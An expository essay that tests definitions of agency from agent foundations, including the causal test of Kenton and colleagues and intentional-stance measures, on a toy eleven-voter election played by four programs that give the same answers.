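# When a Political Simulation Program Counts as an Agent

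## The question, and a small program to test it on

A political simulator is a program that represents parties, governments or voters and computes what they do. Researchers have written such programs to play the superpowers in war games, to reproduce how politicians of a given ideology react to events abroad, and to compete in simulated elections. Some of these programs take a rival's policy as input, estimate where several possible reactions would lead, and select the one that best serves a goal their programmers set.

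That sounds like an agent, a word that economists, philosophers and computer scientists all apply to things that act towards an end. Whether it is one in the sense of agent foundations is harder to say. Agent foundations is the study of what agents are and how they reason. It grew out of research on AI safety, and much of it is mathematical. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles in the field, opens with the engineering problem of building a system that learns and pursues a goal in the real world, and the problem of working out what building one would mean. Most definitions of agency from this field and its neighbours have nothing to do with politics, so answering the question means testing them on actual programs. The easiest place to start is a toy election that anyone can check by hand.

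### Two meanings of "policy"

In politics, a "policy" is a position, such as a tax rate or a stance on a treaty, but in machine learning it is a rule for behaving. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) writes this rule as π(a | h), a possibly random rule that picks the next action a based on the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses "decision rule" for the mapping from the information available at one decision to the choice, and "policy" for all of a player's decision rules together.

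In this report, a platform is the position a party offers to voters, expressed as a point on a scale, and a decision rule is the mapping from what a player observes to what it does. The two can look alike to an observer. A party that never moves from 6 has the platform 6 and the decision rule "stand at 6 against everybody". A party that follows its rival may also be at 6 today, but under a different rule.

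A program that "responds to the rival's policy" could be responding to the rival's platform, or it could be using the way the rival makes decisions to work out how the rival would react to each of the program's possible moves. The second is harder and requires some access to the rival's workings. The toy election involves only platforms.

A best response is the option that scores highest for a player, given what the rival does. Option comparison is the procedure of computing the expected result of several options, scoring each against a goal, and choosing the one with the highest score. A best response exists whether or not anybody computes it, just as a shortest route between two towns exists whether or not anybody has a map. The question is difficult mostly because a player can choose the best response without comparing options, by habit, by luck, or by copying somebody who did compare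 them.

### Eleven voters and two parties

One voter sits at each whole number from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). Two parties each choose a platform from the same eleven points. Each voter backs the nearer party, or gives each party half a vote if both are equally near. Political scientists call this the spatial model of voting. The program plays one party. It observes the rival's platform, and its goal is to win as many votes as possible.

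Suppose the rival stands at 7. If the program stands at 6, the halfway point between the parties is 6.5, so the voters from 0 to 6 back the program and the voters from 7 to 10 back the rival. That is 7 votes to 4. Some alternatives:

| Program's platform | Who backs it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | voters 0 to 5, and half of voter 6 | 6.5 |
| 6 | voters 0 to 6 | 7 |
| 7 | half of every voter | 5.5 |
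| 8 | voters 8 to 10 | 3 |

The other seven platforms also win fewer votes than 6, so 6 is the best response to 7. Each step left from 5 loses another half vote, down to 4 votes at platform 0, while platforms 9 and 10 win 2.5 and 2 votes.

If the program only had to win the election, it would have three best responses, platforms 4, 5 and 6, since each brings in more than half of the eleven votes. It has only one because its goal is to get as many votes as possible.

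The same reasoning covers a rival at any platform r. If the program stands one step to the rival's left, it wins the r voters from 0 to r − 1, and if it stands one step to the right, it wins the 10 − r voters on that side. If it stands where the rival stands, it always wins 5.5 votes. Moving further away on either side loses half a vote per step, because the halfway point moves with the program and leaves more voters on the rival's side. The best score is therefore the largest of r, 10 − r and 5.5. This means the best response to an off-centre rival is one step from the rival towards the centre, and the best response to a rival at 5 is 5. If two such programs take turns responding to each other, they move to the centre and stay there.

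### Four programs with the same answers

Nothing so far settles how the program arrives at 6. Here are four ways to write it.

Fixed-model search contains a list of voter positions, 0 to 10, which the programmer typed in and which never changes. Given the rival's platform, it counts the votes each of the eleven platforms would win from these voters and outputs the platform with the most votes.

Polling search runs the same loop without the list. Before each choice, it polls the voters for their positions and bases its count on the replies.

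The table version lists an answer for each of the eleven possible rival platforms. If the rival's platform is 7, it looks up 7 and outputs 6. It contains no voters or vote counts. Somebody had to work out the answers beforehand, perhaps by running fixed-model search eleven times and writing down the results, but the table version does none of that work when it plays.

The short-rule version has a single instruction, which is to stand one step closer to the centre than the rival, or at the centre if the rival is there.

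With the voters at 0 to 10, all four give these answers:

| Rival's platform | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Votes won | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The agreement holds for all eleven platforms a rival can choose. Each of those platforms has exactly one best response, so the agreement doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

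*Intelligent agents*, a set of slides by Roli adapted from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the standard distinction between an agent function and an agent program. The function maps everything perceived so far to an action, and the program runs on a physical machine to produce that mapping. The toy election has one function and four programs. To produce the full row of answers, each search version scores 121 pairs of platforms, while the table version scores none.

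### Three uses of "agent"

Are the four programs agents? People use the word in at least three ways, and the toy election comes out differently under them.

"Agent" is used most loosely in simulation and game theory, where it means any player, meaning anything that fills a slot in the model and makes moves. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found several of this kind. They mention artificial-life agents, which exist only in an artificial environment on a screen or in memory, and the agents of KidSim, whose designers at Apple required only a persistent piece of software with a specific purpose. The section *Agents* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* goes further and counts the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents. It treats whether an agent has preferences as a modelling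 assumption, so a dog may have preferences in one application and none in another.

All four programs are agents in this sense, and so are the eleven voters and a rival that never moves. This usage is harmless and very common in simulator documentation, but it identifies a thing's place in a model without explaining how the thing works.

A second use comes from the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which defines an agent as anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that this definition depends on what counts as an environment. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then taking in input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings found the same problem with a definition that sounds more demanding.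 They pointed out that if an agent is anything that operates without direct intervention and maximises its performance on some measure, then a transistor is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. But every program meets Russell and Norvig's definition, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular program is an agent.

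Franklin and Graesser narrowed the definition by adding conditions. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails two of these conditions, because its output does not normally change what it will read next month, and it runs once and then stops until someone runs it again.

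If the eleven-voter program runs only once, it fails for the same two reasons. In a campaign of many rounds against a rival who also adjusts, the platform it chooses today helps determine the rival platform it observes tomorrow. It then meets the conditions, because Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's agenda to consist of goals that someone else designed in. However, all four versions of the program meet them. The table version's control structure is about as simple as one can imagine, but so is a thermostat's, and Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat qualifies. Their conditions classify programs by what they connect to and how long they run, not by how they choose.

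Some recent definitions are too strict to be useful here. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets three requirements: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and a representation of the environment that the system keeps up to date. These requirements exclude stateless and purely reactive systems. They also exclude all four programs, since each makes a single choice based on the rival's current platform and carries nothing over to the next round. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves "agency" for persistent, goal-directed computation in an incompletely specified environment that includes humans, whereas the programs' environment of eleven voters on a line is completely specified. These criteria suit the language-model systems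 that prompted them, but they exclude both fixed-model search and the table version, and the difference between those two needs explaining.

The third use does separate them. It comes from Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), who asked in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, and so had to set out the minimum an agent does. They require that an agent be able to create a world-model, which is an internal representation of the world and its own place in it, use that model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. I will call this the deliberative definition.

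Adlam and colleagues give the example of somebody deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10, and the exercise is worth +5. Walking in the rain is then worth −5 and walking in the dry +5, so the expected utility of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. The person does the same sum for the bus and chooses the option with the higher result. Adlam and colleagues stress that this involves copying. The agent makes one copy of its picture of the situation for each option, tries out a different option on each copy, and compares the results. For most of their argument, they drop the probabilities and assume that the agent knows for certain what each action would cause.

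With that simplification, the walk-or-bus story nearly describes fixed-model search, which tries eleven platforms on the same stored electorate, gets a definite vote count for each, and picks the one with the most votes. Polling search does the same with an electorate it has just polled. The table and short-rule versions don't try out platforms or compare vote counts. Adlam and colleagues connect their definition to a ranking of agents in a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Simple reflex agents, which apply fixed rules to whatever they currently perceive, are at the bottom. The thermostat is the usual example, and the table and short-rule versions belong in the same group. Utility-based agents, which score possible outcomes and select the best, are near the top. They are the kind Adlam and colleagues have in mind, and the two search versions are small examples.

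The deliberative definition's first condition, however, requires the ability to *create* a world-model. Fixed-model search uses a model of the voters that its programmer typed in, while polling search at least builds its own from what the voters report. On a strict reading, then, only polling search satisfies the definition.

Wanting a clean yes or no may be a mistake. Adlam and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only correct notion of agency, and they grant that outside the quantum setting the line between modelling and merely mapping inputs to outputs is a matter of degree. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) replaces a single scale with a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, assigning expected values to the available behaviours, selecting among them, planning, learning from surprises, and autonomy. The search versions have the first four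 in simple form. Neither plans a sequence of moves or revises its expectations after an election goes differently from the forecast. The table and the short rule are comparable to a motion-sensitive light switch, Chai and Railton's example of a device with a fixed set of responses and not much agency.

### What agent foundations wants from a definition

A profile is a reasonable way to describe a system that one already understands. Researchers in agent foundations want something that would also work on a system that nobody understands yet. In *Defining agents*, Dovetail, a research group in the field, sets out to find a formal criterion for determining whether a given system contains an agent and, if so, where. The group's motive is safety, because it regards agents as dangerous. It also expects that detecting an agent would probably involve locating the system's world model and values,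 which would be useful for other reasons too.

*Agent* lists the expected parts of an agent. A boundary separates the agent from its environment, with channels for input and output. Inside are a world model, a representation of values, and some mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses both to choose actions. "Agent structure" refers to parts like these. The argument for expecting them is that actions that improve matters in one environment can make them worse in another, so anything that reliably succeeds in a wide variety of environments must be finding out which one it is in and choosing accordingly, which requires some kind of model.

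Levine similarly wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate, and a person chooses goals and pursues them for decades. Levine asks what increases along that scale, but does not yet have a definition. Kenton and colleagues want a definition that rules out success by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent, because the rock would have been the same size even if the pipe were wider. They therefore propose testing whether a system would change its decision rule if its actions had different effects.

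The eleven-voter example shows why such a criterion is hard to find. An outside observer sees only eleven pairs of numbers, each a rival platform and the program's answer, and these are the same for all four versions. The pairs don't determine the program's goal either. A program built to stay as close as possible to its rival on the side nearer the centre, with no regard for votes, would give the same answers. Levine reports the general result that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of model and goal.

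Many people in the field still hope to infer structure from behaviour. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes a conjecture, not yet stated mathematically, that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The toy election is too small to refute it. Its electorate never changes, so it doesn't test behaviour across a wide variety of environments. Its eleven-line table also takes almost no memory, whereas Adlam and colleagues argue that such a table would be impractically large in a complex setting. But the inference fails inside the toy election. Every version plays the best response to every rival, yet only fixed-model search and polling search find it by comparing options. Their answers alone therefore can't justify calling these two versions agents and the table and the short rule mere programs.

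## Whether the program changes its choice when the effects change

The four versions of the eleven-voter program agree because the voters behave the same way every time. If the voters' behavior changes, the versions can disagree. This makes them good subjects for the causal test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, under which a system counts as an agent if it would change its decision rule when its actions had different effects.

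This test starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent does things for reasons. A firm, for example, charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would charge something else. An investigator can apply the test without knowing in advance which part of a system makes the decisions or what the decisions are for, which is usually what the investigator wants to find out. The test also covers what a system would do in situations that never come up, whereas definitions based on how briefly a goal summarises a system's behaviour cover only what it actually does.

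### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and a mouse that heads left gets it with probability 0.3.

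Suppose the cheese is now on the right only one time in ten. The two figures swap, and the mouse does better heading left. They also swap if the cheese is on the right as often as before but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, because setting off to the left is then the more likely way to end up on the right. If the mouse learns of either change and still wants cheese, it will switch to heading left.

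Kenton and colleagues describe this with two layers of variables. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion: the direction the mouse takes, the square it reaches, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on whatever comes before it. The mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice for the square, where the cheese tends to be for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the direction.

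Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms don't depend on one another. For example, the physics that links altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Decision rules break this assumption, because the mouse's rule depends on the ice and the cheese. An arrow from one mechanism to another in a causal graph is therefore a possible sign of an agent.

The two layers also allow two kinds of intervention. Picking up the mouse and putting it on the left square is an object-level intervention. It changes what happens once, after the mouse has chosen, but doesn't change the mouse's rule. Moving the cheese in every trial is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse can learn about it over many trials. *Discovering Agents* takes this distinction from work on causal games, where *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates "pre-policy" from "post-policy"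 questions, about changes made before or after the players settle on their decision rules. Only a change made before then can show whether a player adapts. If the eleven voters voted erratically in one election after both parties had published their platforms, even an ideal party could not change its platform in response.

### Finding the decision and the goal

Given enough experiments, an investigator can work out which variables are decisions and which are goals. The paper's first algorithm takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the variable it changed to the one that responded.

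Some arrows between mechanisms show what an agent wants for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule is one because it passes two checks. First, the mouse still responds to the location when the experimenter cuts off any effects of getting the cheese, though here there are none. Second, the mouse stops responding when its direction no longer affects where it ends up, since it then has no way to influence anything. The arrow from the ice to the decision rule fails the first check. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese.

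Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks "terminal". Their second algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a goal if one runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

With this procedure, we can distinguish goals that we could not distinguish from the eleven answers. A program that only wanted to take office might also stand at 6 against a rival at 7. We can let a coin toss decide who takes office, whatever the vote, and then change how the voters behave. If the program wants votes, it will keep adjusting its platform, which it has no reason to do if it only wants office.

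The paper proves the algorithms correct, but only under five assumptions, some of them demanding. For example, every agent has to play a best response after every intervention, and another assumption in effect rules out agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot both pursue the human's preferences, the second algorithm wrongly reports a single agent. It would presumably do the same with two simulated coalition partners that both maximise the coalition's vote.

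### Contrary voters

The next experiment keeps the rival at 7 but has every voter back the party that is farther away. This is odd behaviour for a voter, but it makes the experiment clean because it changes what every platform achieves without moving the rival or any voter. Each platform's new score is eleven minus its old one.

| Program's platform | Votes if voters back the nearer party | Votes if voters back the farther party |
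|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |

The best response is now 10. The halfway point between 7 and 10 is 8.5, so the nine voters from 0 to 8 are farther from the program than from the rival, and they back the program.

The table version looks up 7, outputs 6 and wins 4 votes. The short-rule version takes its one step towards the centre and also wins 4. Fixed-model search does much more computation but wins 4 as well. In its stored electorate, voters still back the nearer party, so it chooses 6 and predicts 7 votes.

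Polling search moves to 10 and wins 9, provided that it asks each voter which party they would back for each platform the program might adopt. As first described, the program polls voters for their positions. That poll would miss the change, because no voter has moved and the assumption that voters back the nearer party is built into the code that counts the votes. From here on, polling search uses the fuller poll, which leads to the same eleven answers as before with ordinary voters.

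Polling positions still helps when voters move. Suppose that voters again back the nearer party, but voters 0 to 6 all move to 10. A search that polls positions would stand at 8 and win 10 votes, while fixed-model search would stay at 6 and win none. A program can therefore adapt to one change and miss another, so a verdict from the causal test applies only to the changes tested.

Fixed-model search and polling search compare options in the same way, but only polling search responds to the contrary voters. To pass the test, a program must therefore compare options in a way that tracks their actual effects.

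A program can also pass this test without comparing options. It could use a table with 22 lines, eleven answers for ordinary voters and eleven for contrary ones, and ask a single poll question to find out which kind of voter it faces. Against a rival at 7, this program moves from 6 to 10 as promptly as polling search does, without counting votes. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that Kenton and colleagues, among others, model agents from the outside and leave out the internal mechanism that starts an action. It adds that predicting behaviour is different from explaining what causes it. This objection understates the causal test, which intervenes on a system as well as predicting its behaviour. But the 22-line table does show that a program can pass the test for a given change with very little internal processing.

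A table gets unwieldy as the range of changes grows. To cover every arrangement of eleven interchangeable voters on eleven points, for every rival platform, it would need about 3.9 million lines. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, announces a result that adaptation requires an agent to have a causal model. That would connect the test with what goes on inside the program. Given the 22-line table, such a result presumably implies little about structure unless the range of changes is wide.

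### What it takes to be "aware" of a change

One could object that the experiment was unfair to fixed-model search. A firm that hadn't heard about a change in its customers wouldn't change its prices either, and nobody would conclude that the firm isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues do require that information about the change reach the system in a form it can respond to. People can be told about a change, and the mouse can learn about it over repeated trials.

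Fixed-model search gets all its information about voters from the model its programmer typed in. Suppose the programmer stores both the voters' positions and how they vote in one file. The experimenter can then change the voters, the file or both, while keeping the rival at 7.

| Real voters back | Voters in the file back | Program's platform | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearer party | nearer party | 6 | 7 |
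| farther party | nearer party | 6 | 4 |
| nearer party | farther party | 10 | 2 |
| farther party | farther party | 10 | 9 |

The platform depends on the file but not on the voters. An experimenter who always changed both together would see only the top and bottom rows, and might conclude that the program adapts to voters. The first algorithm avoids this mistake by changing one thing at a time, so it would draw an arrow from the file to the decision rule and none from the voters.

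Fixed-model search is therefore an agent with respect to the votes it predicts, but not with respect to actual votes. Editing the file changes which platform gets the most predicted votes, and the program moves to that platform, so it passes the causal test when predicted votes are treated as the goal.

The table version has nothing comparable. Somebody could change its answer for 7 from 6 to 10, but they would be writing a new decision rule by hand. Somebody who edits the voter file supplies a fact, and the search works out the new rule from it.

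A safety proposal for content recommenders raises the same problem. Researchers worried that a recommender trained to get clicks would nudge users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One suggestion was to train the recommender on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the actual user. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, as they commonly do, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model and therefore the recommender's decision rule. The recommender then adapts to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

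Fixed-model search could gain a link like this without any change to its code. If campaign staff used the returns to update the voter file after each election, the program would lose one election to contrary voters and then move to 10. The program, the file and the staff together would adapt to voters, though more slowly than polling search.

Players in the same election can also differ in which changes they know about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes agents that each decide based on the interventions visible to them. If only one party polls voters, it can respond to a change in the voters, while the other party decides as if the change came after its decision. A claim that a simulator adapts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes reached the program and how.

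### Why reacting to the rival proves little

All four versions react to the rival, standing at 6 when the rival is at 7 and at 4 when the rival is at 3. This fits the common description of political simulators as responding to the other side's policy, but it isn't adaptation. Moving the rival changes an input, while the rule that pairs 7 with 6 and 3 with 4 stays the same, just as a thermostat follows the same rule when the temperature changes.

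A more promising experiment changes how the rival chooses. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, worked out when this should matter to a rational player. They call a rival's decision strategically relevant to a player if the player has to know the rival's decision rule to find its own best one. In their example, Alice is thinking of poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks her view of the ocean. Whether the tree dies depends on whether Bob calls a tree doctor when it gets sick, so Alice has to know Bob's rule. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he can see whether the tree is sick.

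In the toy election the program is in Bob's position, because it sees the rival's platform before choosing its own. If the rival is at 7, standing at 6 wins 7 votes, however the rival chose that platform. The best decision rule gives the same eleven answers against every possible rival. Even a perfect agent would therefore keep its rule when the rival's rule changed, so this experiment can't count against any of the four versions.

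If both parties must announce at the same time, the program is in the same situation as Alice. It should stand at 6 against a rival whose rule is to stand at 7, and at 4 against one whose rule is to stand at 3. If it stands at 6 because it expects the rival at 7, but the rival stands at 3, it wins 6 votes when it could have won 7. A change in the rival's rule should therefore change the program's choice, if the program can learn about the change.

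The rival's rule can still matter when the program sees the rival's move. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which one player looks at a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. What the bet reveals about the card depends on the first player's rule for betting. Similarly, if the program in the toy election can't poll, and the rival knows whether the voters are ordinary or contrary, the program needs the rival's rule to interpret its platform. The program should answer 7 with 10 if the rival stands there only when the voters are contrary, and with 6 if the rival stands there only when they are ordinary.

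Kenton and colleagues connect their algorithm to this work. Under their assumptions, the algorithm draws an arrow into a decision rule only from mechanisms strategically relevant to that rule. An investigator testing a simulator should therefore change something that ought to matter to an ideal player. In the toy election, the obvious choice is the voters' behaviour, while changing the rival's rule would be a poor test.

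### Agency inherited from a designer

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so it fails the causal test. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a decision rule by trial and reward, the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different rule, so the training process counts as an agent, but the learned rule generally doesn't once it is frozen.

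The table version lets us check this claim because the same eleven lines could have been produced in different ways. One programmer might have surveyed the voters, run fixed-model search on the results and written down the answers. If the voters had been contrary, the survey would have shown it and the line for 7 would read 10, so this table and its programmer together pass the test. Another programmer might have taken the electorate from a textbook without checking any actual voters. Contrary voters would not have changed that table, so it and its programmer fail. Including the creation process therefore makes a table part of an agent only if that process would have detected the change. To apply the test to a simulator, somebody has to find out how the programmers arrived at its code, because the code alone doesn't show this.

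Including the creation process also makes some strange objects candidates for agency, such as the paper's example of a thermometer. In a model that contains only the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision, because people would have made a different one if they measured temperature on another scale. Kenton and colleagues find this "not unreasonable", since somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer. By the same reasoning, though, a rock inherits some agency if a plumber chose it to block a pipe, but has none if it rolled there.

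Ryan Carey, who had co-written earlier work on causal models of incentives, raised a related point when Kenton and colleagues posted a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a decision rule, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of wanting to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to identify them.

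Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, answered that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. It therefore reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers, and he said the same of the ant. He also suggested a category of "proper agents", whose agency isn't merely inherited from whatever evolved, designed or trained them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed, but some such distinction seems necessary. Without it, every version of the eleven-voter program is part of an agent if its programmer is attentive enough, and there is again no difference between polling search and the table.

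In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, not as a thermostat plus its history of manufacture. The objection matters in practice for a simulator. After the table version's programmer moves to another job, it is still true that contrary voters would have led to a different table, but the table in use will stay at 6 and win 4 votes in every election until somebody replaces it. Anyone who wants to predict what it will do next needs to know whether the process that made it is still running.

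MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues later treated adaptation as a matter of degree. Following Dennett, they distinguish creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They also propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, and to which changes. On this view, a thermostat is an agent to a very low degree. In the contrary-voter experiment, polling search adapts within one election and gets the best possible result. Fixed-model search with staff who revise the file falls 5 votes short of that result in one election and then catches up. The abandoned table falls 5 votes short in every election.

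### Dividing up the variables

Carey's main objection was that the method works on a diagram that somebody has already divided into object-level variables and mechanisms, and a physical system doesn't come divided. Similarly, Leventov thought that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it shows up only through the object-level variable it governs.

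Political simulators suit this test because an experimenter can open the files and change the voters, the rival or the goal one at a time. Kenton and colleagues mention that such experiments are easy to run in software simulations, and Leventov himself concedes that the mechanisms of a simulated environment are explicit and that the person running it can control them.

Everitt replied to Carey that repetition supplies a natural dividing line between the object level and mechanisms. An appendix to the paper illustrates this with a learner that picks one of several slot-machine arms in each round and receives a reward. Its rule for the next round depends on what happened. What happens afresh in each round is object-level, and what persists between rounds is a mechanism. Leaving out the individual rounds and merging each mechanism with its later copies gives a diagram in which the way the arms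 pay out influences the learner's rule. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, develops this into a general method for turning a step-by-step model of learning into a model of where the learning settles. The settled model can represent goal-directed behaviour under certain conditions, though not every such model contains an agent.

This works well for a learner that changes slowly. Leventov pointed out that people, and other agents capable of reflection, can change how they decide after a single event. Polling search can too, and whether it passes the causal test depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Suppose the modeller lists the rival's platform, the program's platform and the votes. When the voters turn contrary, the program's answer to a rival at 7 changes from 6 to 10. Its decision rule has changed, so it passes the test.

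The result changes if the modeller adds the poll replies to the list. The program's decision rule then maps the rival's platform and the replies to a platform of its own. Contrary voters give different replies, so the program chooses a different platform, but the rule stays the same because the code of polling search is as fixed as any trained policy. The algorithm therefore finds no decision in this version of the diagram.

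Repetition doesn't help, because it sorts the variables only after someone has chosen which ones to list. The paper concedes that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice. Kenton wrote in the comments that he expected the *presence* of agency to survive when a modeller uses fewer, coarser variables, but he had no results yet. Polling search looks like a small counterexample, since leaving out the poll makes an agent appear. But the choice of variables could also make a person's agency disappear. If a diagram listed as inputs everything that someone had ever seen or heard, no news could change their decision rule, because the rule would already include a response to it.

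## How well a goal predicts the program's choices

Dennett's own account of agency starts from what he calls the intentional stance rather than from a list of variables. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. If these predictions turn out well, the system is an agent. An observer who takes this stance towards the eleven-voter program asks which platform would win the most votes against a rival at 7, and predicts 6. Predicting from the laws of physics and the way a thing is built, which Dennett calls the physical stance, gives the same answer, but the observer must first trace the signals through a processor.

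One objection is that this makes agency depend on what is convenient for the observer. Anyone who has read the short-rule version's single instruction can predict its choices without mentioning votes, so perhaps that version is an agent only for people who haven't read the instruction. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, make this objection to a related view, on which agency depends on the observer's frame of reference. They argue that agency would then be a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

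In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett replies that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works isn't up to them. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for shares. Countless other movements would have placed the same order, and that pattern exists whether or not anybody uses it, but the Martians miss it unless they also take the intentional stance.

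The reply works only if "predicts well" has a definite meaning, which requires a baseline. Two formal versions of the stance use different ones. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares predictions from a goal with those from a mechanical description of the same behaviour, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares them with blind guessing.

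### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when an observer describes it directly, by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by the goal it optimises. To compare the two descriptions, the observer lists possible devices, gives each a weight, and works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if one of them had produced it. The observer then does the same for a list of goals, assuming that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes errs. Finally, the observer starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to turn the two results into a probability that the system is an agent.

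Suppose the observer considers one goal, winning the most votes, and one kind of device, a table whose answers could be anything. The rival stands at 7 and the program answers 6. An arbitrary table would give that answer with probability 1/11. The observer doesn't know how often a vote-seeking agent errs, so they treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives the best platform, 6, a probability of 1/2. The odds for an agent are 1/2 to 1/11, or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of 85%.

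Suppose the observer now sees one answer to each of the eleven rival platforms. Averaged over the error rates, an agent has a 1 in 12 chance of getting all eleven right. An arbitrary table has a 1 in 11¹¹ chance, or about 1 in 285 billion. The odds in favour of an agent are now about 24 billion to 1.

That result no longer looks conclusive once somebody adds the short rule to the list of devices. Suppose it gets half the weight on the device side, with the same uncertainty about errors. The observer might also consider four goals, each with a quarter of the weight: winning the most votes, standing as far left as possible, standing as far right as possible, and standing at the centre.

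| Devices considered | Goals considered | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary tables | most votes | over 99.99% |
| arbitrary tables, short rule | most votes | 67% |
| arbitrary tables, short rule | most votes, far left, far right, centre | 33% |

The eleven answers are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because the observer's lists change. With the same lists, all four versions of the program get the same verdict, since they give the same answers. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the observer and call the probability subjective. Their borderline example, taken from Dennett, is the thermostat, for which "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The short rule and the goal of winning votes are also about equally simple.

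One problem is that the toy election has so little behaviour to summarise. Specifying one of eleven platforms takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, so an arbitrary table of eleven answers takes about 38 bits. That is less than five characters of ordinary text, and describing the program by a goal can't save more than those 38 bits. Watching more elections doesn't help, because the eleven answers already cover every rival platform. The saving is far larger for AlphaGo, which plays the board game go. Orseau and colleagues point out that its policy network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of that network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is a short sentence. On their view, then, a purely reactive program can strongly invite the intentional stance, and the table version invites it only weakly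 because the table is so small.

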